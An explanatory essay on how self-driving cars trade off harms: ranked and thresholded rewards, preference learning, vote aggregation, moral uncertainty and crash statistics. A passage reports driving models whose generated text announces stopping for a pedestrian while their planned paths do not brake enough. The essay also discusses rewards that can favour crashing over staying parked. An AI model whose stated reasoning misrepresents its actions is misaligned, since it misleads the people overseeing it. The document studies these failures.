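Thresholds are harder to build into Q-learning, a relative of the SARSA method that Wu and Lin used. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Q-learning programs with thresholds perform very poorly in most cases, because the values they try to learn don't depend on the current state alone. For example, a car with a fixed allowance of risk for each trip would need to keep track of how much it had already used.

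Slack limits how much worse a result may be than the best possible one, as in "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could", whereas a threshold sets how good the result must be in absolute terms. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) ranks the machine's task first and avoiding side effects second, and allows slack on the task. Because the two are ranked, designers can measure them in different units, such as minutes and the cost of cleaning a rug.

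Their fuller account, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), tests this on a simulated car that splashes through puddles. The car loses 1 point for crossing a square of the map at high speed and 2 points at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed brings a separate penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 if not. Suppose a trip crosses 20 squares with three puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian. The table shows the car's best results with different amounts of slack.

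| Slack | Puddles taken slowly | Cost of the trip | Penalty for splashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | The one beside the pedestrian | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | That one and one other | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | All three | 23 | 0 |

To find the slack that prevents all splashing, the researchers forbid every action that splashes, plan the trip again and subtract the old cost from the new one. Here that gives 3, or 15% of the original cost. In their tests, the required slack was also typically within 15% of the original cost. More slack tended to reduce the penalty and made little difference to the cost of the trip. The method uses all the available slack even for a small benefit, so setting it generously may make trips much slower for slightly fewer splashes.

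Because the task ranks first, the order would have to be reversed for a harm as serious as a pedestrian's death. The slack would then be the extra risk to pedestrians that the car may accept for a faster trip. If the safest available manoeuvre had a risk of 0.05, a slack of 0.002 would allow a risk of up to 0.052. With a threshold of 0.002 instead, the car would have to take the safest manoeuvre, because none would meet the threshold.

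Some planners rank the road users themselves. Li and Okhrin describe a 2020 method by Wang and others that ranks road users by priority and chooses the car's path to reduce their risk of collision in that order. If pedestrians come first, a small gain for a pedestrian again justifies any danger to people in vehicles. A strict ranking also has no limit like the European experts' condition that protecting one group must not raise total harm to another, unless a designer adds one.

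Planning with risk-aware rules also requires searching through many possible policies. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a program that groups similar policies, tests the one at the centre of each group and calculates how far the risk of the others could differ from it. If the centre has a risk of 0.010 and no policy in the group can differ by more than 0.002, the whole group passes a threshold of 0.015. The program discards groups that cannot contain the best policy and applies the next rule to the rest. If it runs out of time, it returns the best policy so far, with a limit on how far that policy could be from the best possible one. The limit is valid only if the designer knows how quickly risk can change from one policy to another, which may be difficult to establish in real traffic. Wongpiromsarn tested the program on a simulated highway merge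 with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort.

### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national and even global regulations, drawn up after informed public debate, should set the rules and priorities for safety and liability, and that engineers should not decide the most important priorities. Manufacturers could then add their own rules below the regulated ones, because a lower rule can't overturn a preference that the higher rules have settled. The researchers put human safety at the top and consider every other priority open to discussion.

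Another option is to adjust the order to fit people's judgments. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for self-driving software, starts with an order chosen by experts and a collection of human preferences. A program tries swapping each pair of rule groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the preferences, and repeats until no swap helps. A more cautious version preserves the general structure of the experts' order. Both resulting orders agreed with people significantly better than the original did. Some improvement is to be expected because the program searches for agreement, and agreement doesn't make an order fair, as with the Moral Machine's votes.

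Setting the order of the rules may also constrain manufacturers less than regulators expect. Wongpiromsarn imagines a regulator supplying a rulebook and a designer adding a risk measure and a threshold to each rule. In the example with pedestrians beside the lane, each of the four trajectories was best under some choice of measures and thresholds, even though the order of the rules never changed. A regulator who fixed only the order would have allowed a manufacturer to choose any of them, including the one most likely to hit a pedestrian.

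## Learning the trade-off from human judgments

Weights, cost limits and rankings all require someone to state how harms compare. Another approach is to show people pairs of outcomes, ask which is better, and have a program work out the numbers from their answers. Most people would struggle to say how many points to deduct for a jolt or a broken leg, but they can usually say which of two trips went better.

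### From choices to scores

Engineers call the program that works out the numbers a reward model. It gives each outcome a score, R. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that someone prefers outcome A to outcome B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. The reward model scores a longer stretch of driving by adding up the scores for each step. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest score.

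If 75 out of 100 people prefer swerving to braking in the pedestrian case, the formula fits best when swerving scores ln(75/25), or about 1.1, higher than braking. If 99 people prefer it, the gap is about 4.6.

The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one outcome over the other, which may differ from how much better they think it is. Suppose 99% of people would rather scrape a fence than hit a dog, and 99% would rather hit a dog than a person. If scraping the fence scores 0, hitting the dog scores −4.6 and hitting the person −9.2. Because scores add up, hitting three dogs counts as worse than hitting one person, although nobody compared those outcomes. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, give a similar warning about kidney transplants. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't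 follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much. Designers who anticipate the problem can reduce it by asking people to compare hitting several dogs with hitting one person.

Some recent methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes several such driving programs, including one that combines similarity to human driving with safety scores from written rules so that the car doesn't learn manoeuvres that look human but are dangerous. The survey warns that the results depend heavily on which pairs the designers choose for people to compare. If no pair includes an animal, the car learns nothing about animals from the choices, which leaves the same gap as an incomplete reward.

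Designers can also ask people to judge safety separately. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), people compared simulated cars at a junction and in a U-turn by how well they completed the task, and separately labelled each trip safe or unsafe. Adding the safety labels helped the cars learn to drive safely, though the test used only ten trips per method in each of three training runs. With only two labels, a near miss with a dog would also be marked the same as a pedestrian's death.

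### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied preference learning to crashes that braking can't prevent. They wrote 200 scenarios, used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing. In each scenario, the program chose once between keeping its course, swerving left and swerving right. It received 40 numbers describing the situation, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The numbers match features of the CARLA simulator, but the study didn't simulate any driving.

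The researchers wrote a codebook that gives each scenario two official answers. The "utilitarian" answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is to keep course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40. The "Kantian" answer is always to keep course. It is named after Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never use people merely as means.

Separately, two people from a college, neither with any training in these moral theories, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A Bradley–Terry model learned scores from their choices, and the program's reward combined three terms:

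total = 0.3 × base + 0.7 × learned + λ × explicit.

The base term covers basic safety constraints, and the learned term comes from the raters. The explicit term applies one of the moral theories directly, for example by subtracting 100 for swerving into a pedestrian, but λ was 0 by default. The researchers also limited the learned score to between −3 and 3, so the raters' choices could change an outcome's total by at most 2.1 points in either direction, however strong their preference.

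After two million training steps, the program trained on human preferences gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A version trained on the environment's reward instead of human ratings peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the program accurately learned this preference. They report that it chose self-sacrifice over the utilitarian answer in about half the scenarios. They also cite evidence that people judge harm caused by action more severely than harm caused by inaction.

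A simpler explanation is that the program never learned to swerve left. It didn't swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of them. If the test scenarios had the same mix, the program agreed with the utilitarian rule in 17 of the 20 where the answer was to keep course or swerve right, and its failure to swerve left accounts for nearly all its errors. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50%.

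The moral explanation also fits the details poorly. A reluctance to act should count against both swerves, yet the program swerved right. Self-sacrifice is an even stranger explanation, because the codebook counts only pedestrians, so sacrificing the passenger to spare more pedestrians would agree with the utilitarian answer. The paper reports what the trained program did but not how often the two raters chose self-sacrifice, which would be the most direct evidence for its claim.

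Mbrice and colleagues deny that the result reflects a failure of the model. Yet they write in the caption of one graph that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences, meaning that it learned chance patterns in a small sample. They treat the Kantian version as a check that the training worked, since that version reliably learned to keep course. But that check only required the program to give the same answer every time, so it can't rule out a fault that makes a program stop using one of its actions.

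The 42.5% and 90.3% also aren't directly comparable, because the first is a test result and the second is the highest point reached in training. On 40 scenarios, 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%, so the 90.3% must come from some other count. Still, the 90.3% is some evidence that the program could learn the utilitarian rule from a reward that favours it. The researchers acknowledge that two raters can't represent people in general, and that they can't tell one rater's peculiarities from a wider pattern.

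### Averaging a million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to build a voting-based system that could resolve a dilemma in a split second. They meant it only as a last resort, when neither engineering nor law determines what the car should do.

Their program estimates how much weight each visitor gives to 23 features of an outcome, such as whether the victims are passengers, whether they are crossing legally and how many there are, then averages each weight over all the visitors. In a dilemma, the car multiplies each option's features by the average weights, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest score. The researchers proved that, under their model of preferences, this option would be a winner under most common voting rules, so the car doesn't need to run a vote.

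Averaging the individual models gave the same result as a simulated election among them in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so the shortcut loses little. These figures don't show how well each model represents its visitor. In a test with artificial voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% after 100. The real visitors made only about 14 choices each, though later work improved the models by pooling information across visitors.

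The system can't settle the pedestrian case, because the Moral Machine's dilemmas contain no probabilities or degrees of harm.

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its size suggests. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagine two groups, each with members who all agree. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, a wider angle between the arrows means more disagreement. Their geometry implies that a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart.

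Dishonest answers make this worse, because the majority can exaggerate its weights in whatever direction cancels the minority's influence. If the answers reach a point where neither group can gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues also discuss letting a randomly chosen voter decide each case. That removes the incentive to lie, but a car might then protect a pedestrian one day and sacrifice her in the same situation the next. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) found many voting rules with desirable properties, so designers still have to choose among them.

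### Doubt about which moral theory is right

One person can also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman represent this doubt with *credences*, the probabilities that someone assigns to each theory being correct. These probabilities have to come from the designer or a survey.

In their "double trolley" experiment, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The program can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man in front of it to stop it. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a rule-based theory counts only harm the program causes and treats pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley. The table shows both theories' scores when five people are on the main track.

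| Action | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Utilitarian, rescaled | Rule-based, rescaled | Average of rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The theories have no common unit, so multiplying each original score by the credence in its theory and adding the results gives a ranking that can depend on how each theory's scores are scaled. With equal credences, diverting the trolley comes out best. Multiplying every rule-based score by 1,000 expresses the same preferences but makes doing nothing the best action.

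One remedy, called Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes, weighted by its credence. For each theory, a separate sub-program learns to cast the votes to that theory's advantage. In the double trolley experiment, the program took the action favoured by the theory with the higher credence and, apart from minor artefacts, never diverted the trolley. Each sub-program had learned to put its whole budget on its first choice, which left no votes for the compromise of diverting the trolley.

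The other remedy, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation (their typical spread), as the "rescaled" columns show for a single decision. The change of units then has no effect, and diverting the trolley wins at any utilitarian credence between 0.25 and 0.75. The program in the experiment also chose this compromise when the credences were similar.

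Variance voting has a different weakness. Suppose the program can only let the trolley hit five people or divert it towards one, and it has a credence of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory. It diverts the trolley. Now add a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the rule-based one. Neither theory favours this action, but the program switches to doing nothing. Variance voting rescales the utilitarian scores to account for the huge new harm, which makes the difference between one victim and five almost disappear. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their experiment. A car can almost always do something terrible, such as driving into a crowd, so its choice between two ordinary manoeuvres could depend on which terrible actions its engineers had listed.

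*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories, with ties allowed, and express uncertainty between them. If one theory ranks strictly above another, the problem with strict priority returns, because a tiny difference under the higher theory outweighs any difference under the lower one.

### Language models and judges as teachers

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use language models instead. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) used GPT-3.5 to score events from −10 to 10 for a program moving around a grid. In one test, every route to the exit involved either breaking ten vases or killing a person. GPT-3.5 scored breaking a vase −3 and killing the person −10, so breaking all ten vases totaled −30 and the route that killed the person scored higher.

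When Wang asked the model to compare the whole routes, its answer favored breaking the vases. The program then received a small bonus for each step of that route, and by the end of the test it no longer killed the person. The problem arose partly because the scale stopped at −10. But the model's scores for single events also contradicted its comparison of the whole routes, much as the scores for one dog and one person can imply a trade-off that nobody endorsed. A survey of 15 people mostly supported the scores for single events, so such a survey can miss this fault.

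Dubey and colleagues adapted Wu and Lin's rescue task and had GPT-4o-mini rate each action from five moral perspectives, including consequences, duties and care for others. On the simulated road, the resulting program had more collisions than one trained only on the driving task, but it rescued more people than the program trained on simulated human feedback. When the ratings were based on consequences alone, the car tended to stay in its lane and rescued fewer people, which is surprising for a theory that judges actions by their results. In the milk task, the model sometimes identified a sleeping baby on the right and judged that waking it would be wrong, but still recommended going right. A larger model handled the layout better.

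Dubey and colleagues combined the five ratings using a method designed for sensors, which gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. This makes sense for thermometers, because one that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but it may give too little weight to a moral theory that is right despite disagreeing with the other four.

Language models' answers may also hide how uncertain people are. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note that people are often very uncertain about moral dilemmas, while language models tend to be overconfident. If a language model always picks the same option where people would split almost evenly, a Bradley–Terry model trained on its choices will give the two options very different scores.

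In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a judge teaches a delivery robot duties instead of scores. The robot has to cross a bridge, where it might push people into the water and where people sometimes fall in by themselves. If the robot ignores someone who is drowning, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule linking a person in the water to a duty to rescue them. If this conflicts with the duty not to push anyone off the bridge, further corrections teach the robot which duty comes first. One part of the software then blocks forbidden moves, while a separately trained part carries out rescues.

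Anyone can inspect the rules that such a robot has learned, which is harder with a reward model. But the rules' order of priority depends on the judge, and in Dargasz's experiments the judge was another program following written rules. The thesis also discusses the objection that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. For example, a robot that puts rescue first might push one person into the water for a slim chance of saving another.

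Few of these methods have faced anything like driving, as the table shows.

| Work | Source of the judgments | Test |
|---|---|---|
| *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* | Human raters | Simulated junction and U-turn |
| Dubey and colleagues | A language model | Simple five-lane road and a grid world |
| Mbrice and colleagues | Two human raters | Written crash scenarios, one decision each |
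| Noothigattu and colleagues | 1.3 million website visitors | Moral Machine dilemmas |
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Scores set by the researchers | Grid worlds |
| Wang | A language model | Grid worlds |
| Dargasz | A rule-following program | Grid world with a bridge |

### When raters disagree

Suppose 55% of answers favour swerving in the pedestrian case and 45% favour braking. A Bradley–Terry model would score swerving only 0.2 higher than braking, which could mean that everyone finds the choice close or that the raters are split into two camps, each certain of its answer. In both cases, a policy that maximizes the score swerves every time, even though only a narrow majority of answers favoured swerving.

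Researchers can tell these cases apart by keeping each person's answers separate. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains one reward model per rater, then combines their predictions for each pair by vote. Disagreement remains visible until the vote, but the result still depends on the voting rule.

Some raters contradict themselves. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three answers, and the best fit gives every outcome the same score. Equal scores are reasonable if she was guessing, but her opinion of an outcome may depend on what else the car could have done. She may find hitting a parked car acceptable when the alternative was hitting a child, but careless when the car could have stopped.

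Raters' answers may also depend on the viewpoint they take, like those of the survey respondents who approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but were reluctant to buy one. A reward model could therefore learn a different trade-off from raters who imagine themselves as pedestrians than from raters who imagine themselves as passengers.

Asking raters for their reasons can at least show what their answers mean. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters pick the better of two clips and mark their reasons from a fixed list. Similar labels could have shown whether the two raters in the study by Mbrice and colleagues were really rewarding self-sacrifice. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that combining ethical aims into a single reward can hide the trade-offs between them, and argues for keeping them separate.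 Someone must then weigh or rank the aims, a task that learning from preferences was meant to make easier.

Preference data is most convincing when people agree regardless of how researchers frame the question. If nearly everyone wants a car to brake harder for a dog on an empty road, whether they imagine being the passenger or the dog's owner, a reward that discourages braking is probably wrong. People would probably disagree about whether the car should swerve in the pedestrian case. A survey could measure that disagreement, but even a large majority in favor of swerving wouldn't give the three people it endangers a reason to accept the risk.

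## What simulated driving tests show about real cars

Simple simulators, recorded traffic and written dilemmas each leave out something that matters on a real road. A car trained on people's answers to these dilemmas can still fail to brake for a child, even if those people agree that it should.

### What each kind of test can reveal

| Kind of test | Do others react to the car? | Does it test perception? | Does it count harm by victim? |
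|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes and features (Wu and Lin's highway) | Little or not at all | No, the program receives distances | Yes, for victims the designers included |
| Lists of dilemmas (the Moral Machine) | No | No | Yes |
| Replayed traffic (Li and Okhrin) | Usually not | No, the program receives positions | Sometimes |
| Full simulators (CARLA) | Yes, by programmed rules | Only on computer-generated images | Possible, but often one total |
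| Edited camera scenes | No | Yes | By type of object, not by injury |
| Crash records | Yes | Yes | For people, but in small numbers |

When a test replays recorded traffic, pedestrians won't jump back from the car, and drivers won't brake to let it merge. This can make the test too hard, but also too easy, because nobody changes their mind when the car comes close. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a training method that can replay some of the traffic so that the program also meets drivers who don't react to it.

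Simulated traffic that does react to the car can also be misleading. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested programs that had learned by self-play, in which the other cars in the simulator run the same program. After up to 100 billion training steps, the programs caused few collisions among copies of themselves but did worse among cars that followed a standard formula for keeping distance. A more detailed reward didn't solve the problem. A low collision rate in a simulator is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the other cars drive.

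A single total can also hide who gets hit. Suppose a company compares two versions of its software over 10,000 simulated trips. The new version steers round stopped vehicles more readily, which takes it closer to the kerb. Suppose also that one in 500 collisions with a vehicle is fatal, compared with one in ten collisions with a pedestrian.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 96 | 72 |
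| Collisions with pedestrians | 4 | 8 |
| All collisions | 100 | 80 |
| Expected deaths | 0.59 | 0.94 |

With the new version, total collisions fall by a fifth, but collisions with pedestrians double and expected deaths rise by about 60%. A reward that penalises every collision equally would also favour the new version, so the problem would not show up in training or in the test.

Even breaking crashes down by type can hide a group of victims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that its crash data have a category for pedestrians, but that crashes with cyclists and scooter riders fall under "Multiple Vehicle Collision".

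### Pedestrians added to real camera scenes

CARLA's images are synthetic, so a program that learned from real cameras may do badly there for reasons unrelated to safety. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by drawing hazards into real images. It uses 3,228 moments from NAVSIM, a widely used collection of recorded driving scenes, and 1,045 from a dataset published by the chip maker NVIDIA. The car was travelling at 5 to 40 km/h in all of them.

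The researchers added a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car to separate copies of each scene, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The object blocked the point that the moving car's front bumper reached 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording.

Each driving model made one plan from the original images and another from the edited ones, and the researchers scored the first four seconds of each for safety around the inserted object. The plan from the original images shows what would happen if the model ignored the object. If 20% of those plans happened to be safe and 35% of the plans from the edited images were safe, the model's reaction raised the share of safe plans by 15 percentage points.

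Theodoridis and colleagues tested six models. Four are built on AI models that process images and language, and two (DriveWAM and SimWAM) are built on models that generate video. The table shows their gains in percentage points when the hazard is two seconds away.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
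| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The best case was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian in the NVIDIA scenes, where 62% of the plans were still unsafe. Some hazards were too close for any car to stop, but leaving those out barely changed the gains. Many plans hardly changed. For example, when a crossing pedestrian appeared, 35% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than five centimetres on average.

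Mistaking the inserted figures for flaws in the image is unlikely to be the main explanation for the models' poor results, because ordinary object-detection software found 99.3% of the figures. Three of the models also did badly with real stationary vehicles, in scenes where the researchers changed only the speed that the model received for its own car. At 1.5 seconds before collision, when moderate braking would have been enough, at most 1% of their plans were safe.

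The models' weaker reactions to pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes aren't evidence that they rank cars above people. Each edited scene had only one inserted hazard, so no model had to choose between a pedestrian and a car. Alpamayo 1.5 also reacted more to cars in the NAVSIM scenes but more to pedestrians in the NVIDIA ones, which a fixed ranking wouldn't explain. Its camera set-up in the NAVSIM scenes differed from the one it had trained with. In the NVIDIA scenes, the two Alpamayo models described the inserted car as stationary only 33% and 24% of the time, perhaps because the vehicles ahead in their training data were usually moving. A crossing pedestrian may also walk out of the way, so mild braking is often enough.

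The Alpamayo models generate a short text about the situation before they plan a path. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the text nearly always changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing or stopping. An investigator who read only the text would have thought the car was about to stop, but most of the plans didn't slow the car enough to avoid a collision. The two models identified standing pedestrians about equally often, but by the end of the plan Alpamayo 1.5 had slowed by 13.0 km/h on average and Alpamayo 2 by only 7.7 km/h. Even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models' plans hit the object in most scenes.

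The researchers scored the plans without driving them, so these figures aren't crash rates. A real car keeps making new plans and might brake harder a moment later. It may also have a separate emergency-braking system. Either could help when a pedestrian is two seconds away, but hardly at all at half a second.

### What is public about current rewards

Carmakers and robotaxi companies could settle some of these questions by publishing their reward functions. Waymo's safety page gives crash counts and outlines how the company approves new software, but it doesn't include a reward function. Research papers give more detail about reward functions, but they describe experimental systems.

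Several of them follow GigaFlow, a self-play system that researchers at Apple described in 2025. It trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated road, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, uses a similar reward. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at a speed of v metres per second is

C × (1 + 0.1v),

where C is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is 2C at 10 metres per second and 3C at 20, although the car has four times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. Another random number, between 0 and 0.01, sets the penalty for each time step of harsh braking or turning. For a simulated driver with a C of 0.1 and the highest comfort penalty, hitting a vehicle at 10 metres per second costs 0.2 points, the same as 20 time steps of harsh braking.

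The random numbers are meant to fill the simulator with varied traffic, which deliberately includes reckless drivers. The program receives the numbers as inputs and learns to drive in many styles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* also randomizes the weights during training, then fixes them when the trained program drives. Someone can read and change an exchange rate of this kind without retraining the car, which might help a regulator. But Sisask's collision penalty is for hitting another vehicle, so hitting a pedestrian would need a separate C.

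Some recent rewards are simpler. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated drivers with 1 point for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A car can continue after a crash, so one that hits something once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than the 0 for staying parked. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in older rewards. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) records only whether a collision happened, so the penalty doesn't depend on how hard the car hits something. The weight of the penalty can change during training, so designers could start with a lighter one, as Knox and colleagues suggested.

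*SPACeR* (2025) warns that a car trained only to maximize reward may drive unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It therefore also rewards the car for driving as a large model of human drivers would. As with ethics shaping, the car may learn people's bad habits along with their good ones.

Other driving models, such as ReCogDrive and SimWAM, first learned to imitate human drivers and then improved through reinforcement learning. Their reward was NAVSIM's driving score, which combines measures such as at-fault collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Theodoridis and colleagues tested each model after every stage of training. The table gives the gains in percentage points for hazards two seconds away and cars travelling below 20 km/h.

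| Model and stage | Driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, general driving tasks | 84.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

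The driving score rose at every stage, but reactions to hazards weakened. This is probably because ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so a model can improve its score without learning to handle them. Reinforcement learning wasn't the main cause, since ReCogDrive's reactions weakened most at the imitation stage, when its developers also changed the part that plans the path.

Adding dangerous scenes to the reinforcement learning might not help much. The method these models use generates several plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every plan hits the pedestrian and scores 0, none is above average, so none is reinforced. Theodoridis and colleagues tried 300 dangerous scenes with 32 plans for each. Scores differed within only 26.3% of the groups, and training would have reinforced a safe plan in just 1.3% of them. Raising the penalty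 to a million points makes no difference when all 32 plans hit the pedestrian, because it lowers every score equally.

They therefore gave ReCogDrive examples of braking to copy. For a car with speed v₀ and a distance Δs in which to stop, the necessary braking is

a = v₀² / (2Δs).

The researchers set the stopping point one metre before the object and limited braking to 8 m/s², roughly the most a car can manage on a dry road. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead needs to brake at only 2.6 m/s². If the pedestrian is 5 metres ahead, the car brakes at the limit and hits her at about 4.5 metres per second instead of 10, so it still learns from the example to slow down.

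A third of the training scenes had a hazard in the car's path. Another third had the same objects beside the path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake whenever it detected an edited image, and the rest were ordinary scenes. After 276 training steps, the average gain across all objects and distances rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the driving score fell from 86.2 to 86.0.

The retrained model also braked for animals, although its new training scenes contained none and no one had decided how much an animal's life should count. In 291 scenes with a standing animal in the car's path, the gain rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. With real stationary vehicles, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The braking in the examples depends only on the car's speed and its distance from the object, so it would be the same for a dog as for a child, even with a truck close behind.

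### Crash records for pedestrians and cyclists

On real roads, other people react to the car, and the car's cameras have to detect them. Waymo's own count covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, 86% fewer than the 65 expected.

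Waymo doesn't publish uncertainty intervals for these two figures. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the usual calculation for small counts gives 95% intervals of about 84% to 97% for the pedestrian reduction and 74% to 94% for the cyclist reduction. The benchmark is also uncertain, because it assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reductions would still be about 89% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists.

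The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary of the study, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than the human benchmarks.

An independent count is less conclusive. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. American insurers fund the IIHS, which is a research organization. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A rate ratio of 1 would mean Waymo's cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers.

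| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | About 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With pedestrians | 1 | About 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With cyclists | 3 | About 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is clear, but the intervals for pedestrians and cyclists both include 1, so these data can't show whether Waymo's cars were safer for either group. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that on a limited scale the cars are safer than human drivers. That is a fair reading of the total, but the pedestrian and cyclist figures neither support nor contradict it.

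Most of the 50 million miles are probably also among the 56.7 million in the peer-reviewed study, yet the results for cyclists differ widely. The peer-reviewed study counts crashes that cause an injury, while the IIHS counts crashes serious enough to report. Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, while the IIHS uses whole urban areas. If the taxis spend more time in districts with many cyclists, the IIHS comparison puts them at a disadvantage. The counts are also small, so a single judgment can change the result. Teoh and colleagues judged only 6 of 39 pedestrian collisions, from all companies, to be possibly worth reporting. One more such collision involving a driverless Waymo car would have doubled Waymo's rate.

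Overall injury rates can also mislead because empty cars lower them without protecting anyone outside. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists avoid this problem.

Waymo's results also may not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found about 14 crashes per million driverless miles for Waymo in San Francisco, and 59 and 64 for Cruise under its two permits. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but compares the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile. The mix can be misleading. If crashes with vehicles fell from 95 to 19 and crashes with pedestrians fell from 5 to 3, the pedestrians' share would rise from 5% to about 14%, even though the cars hit fewer pedestrians.

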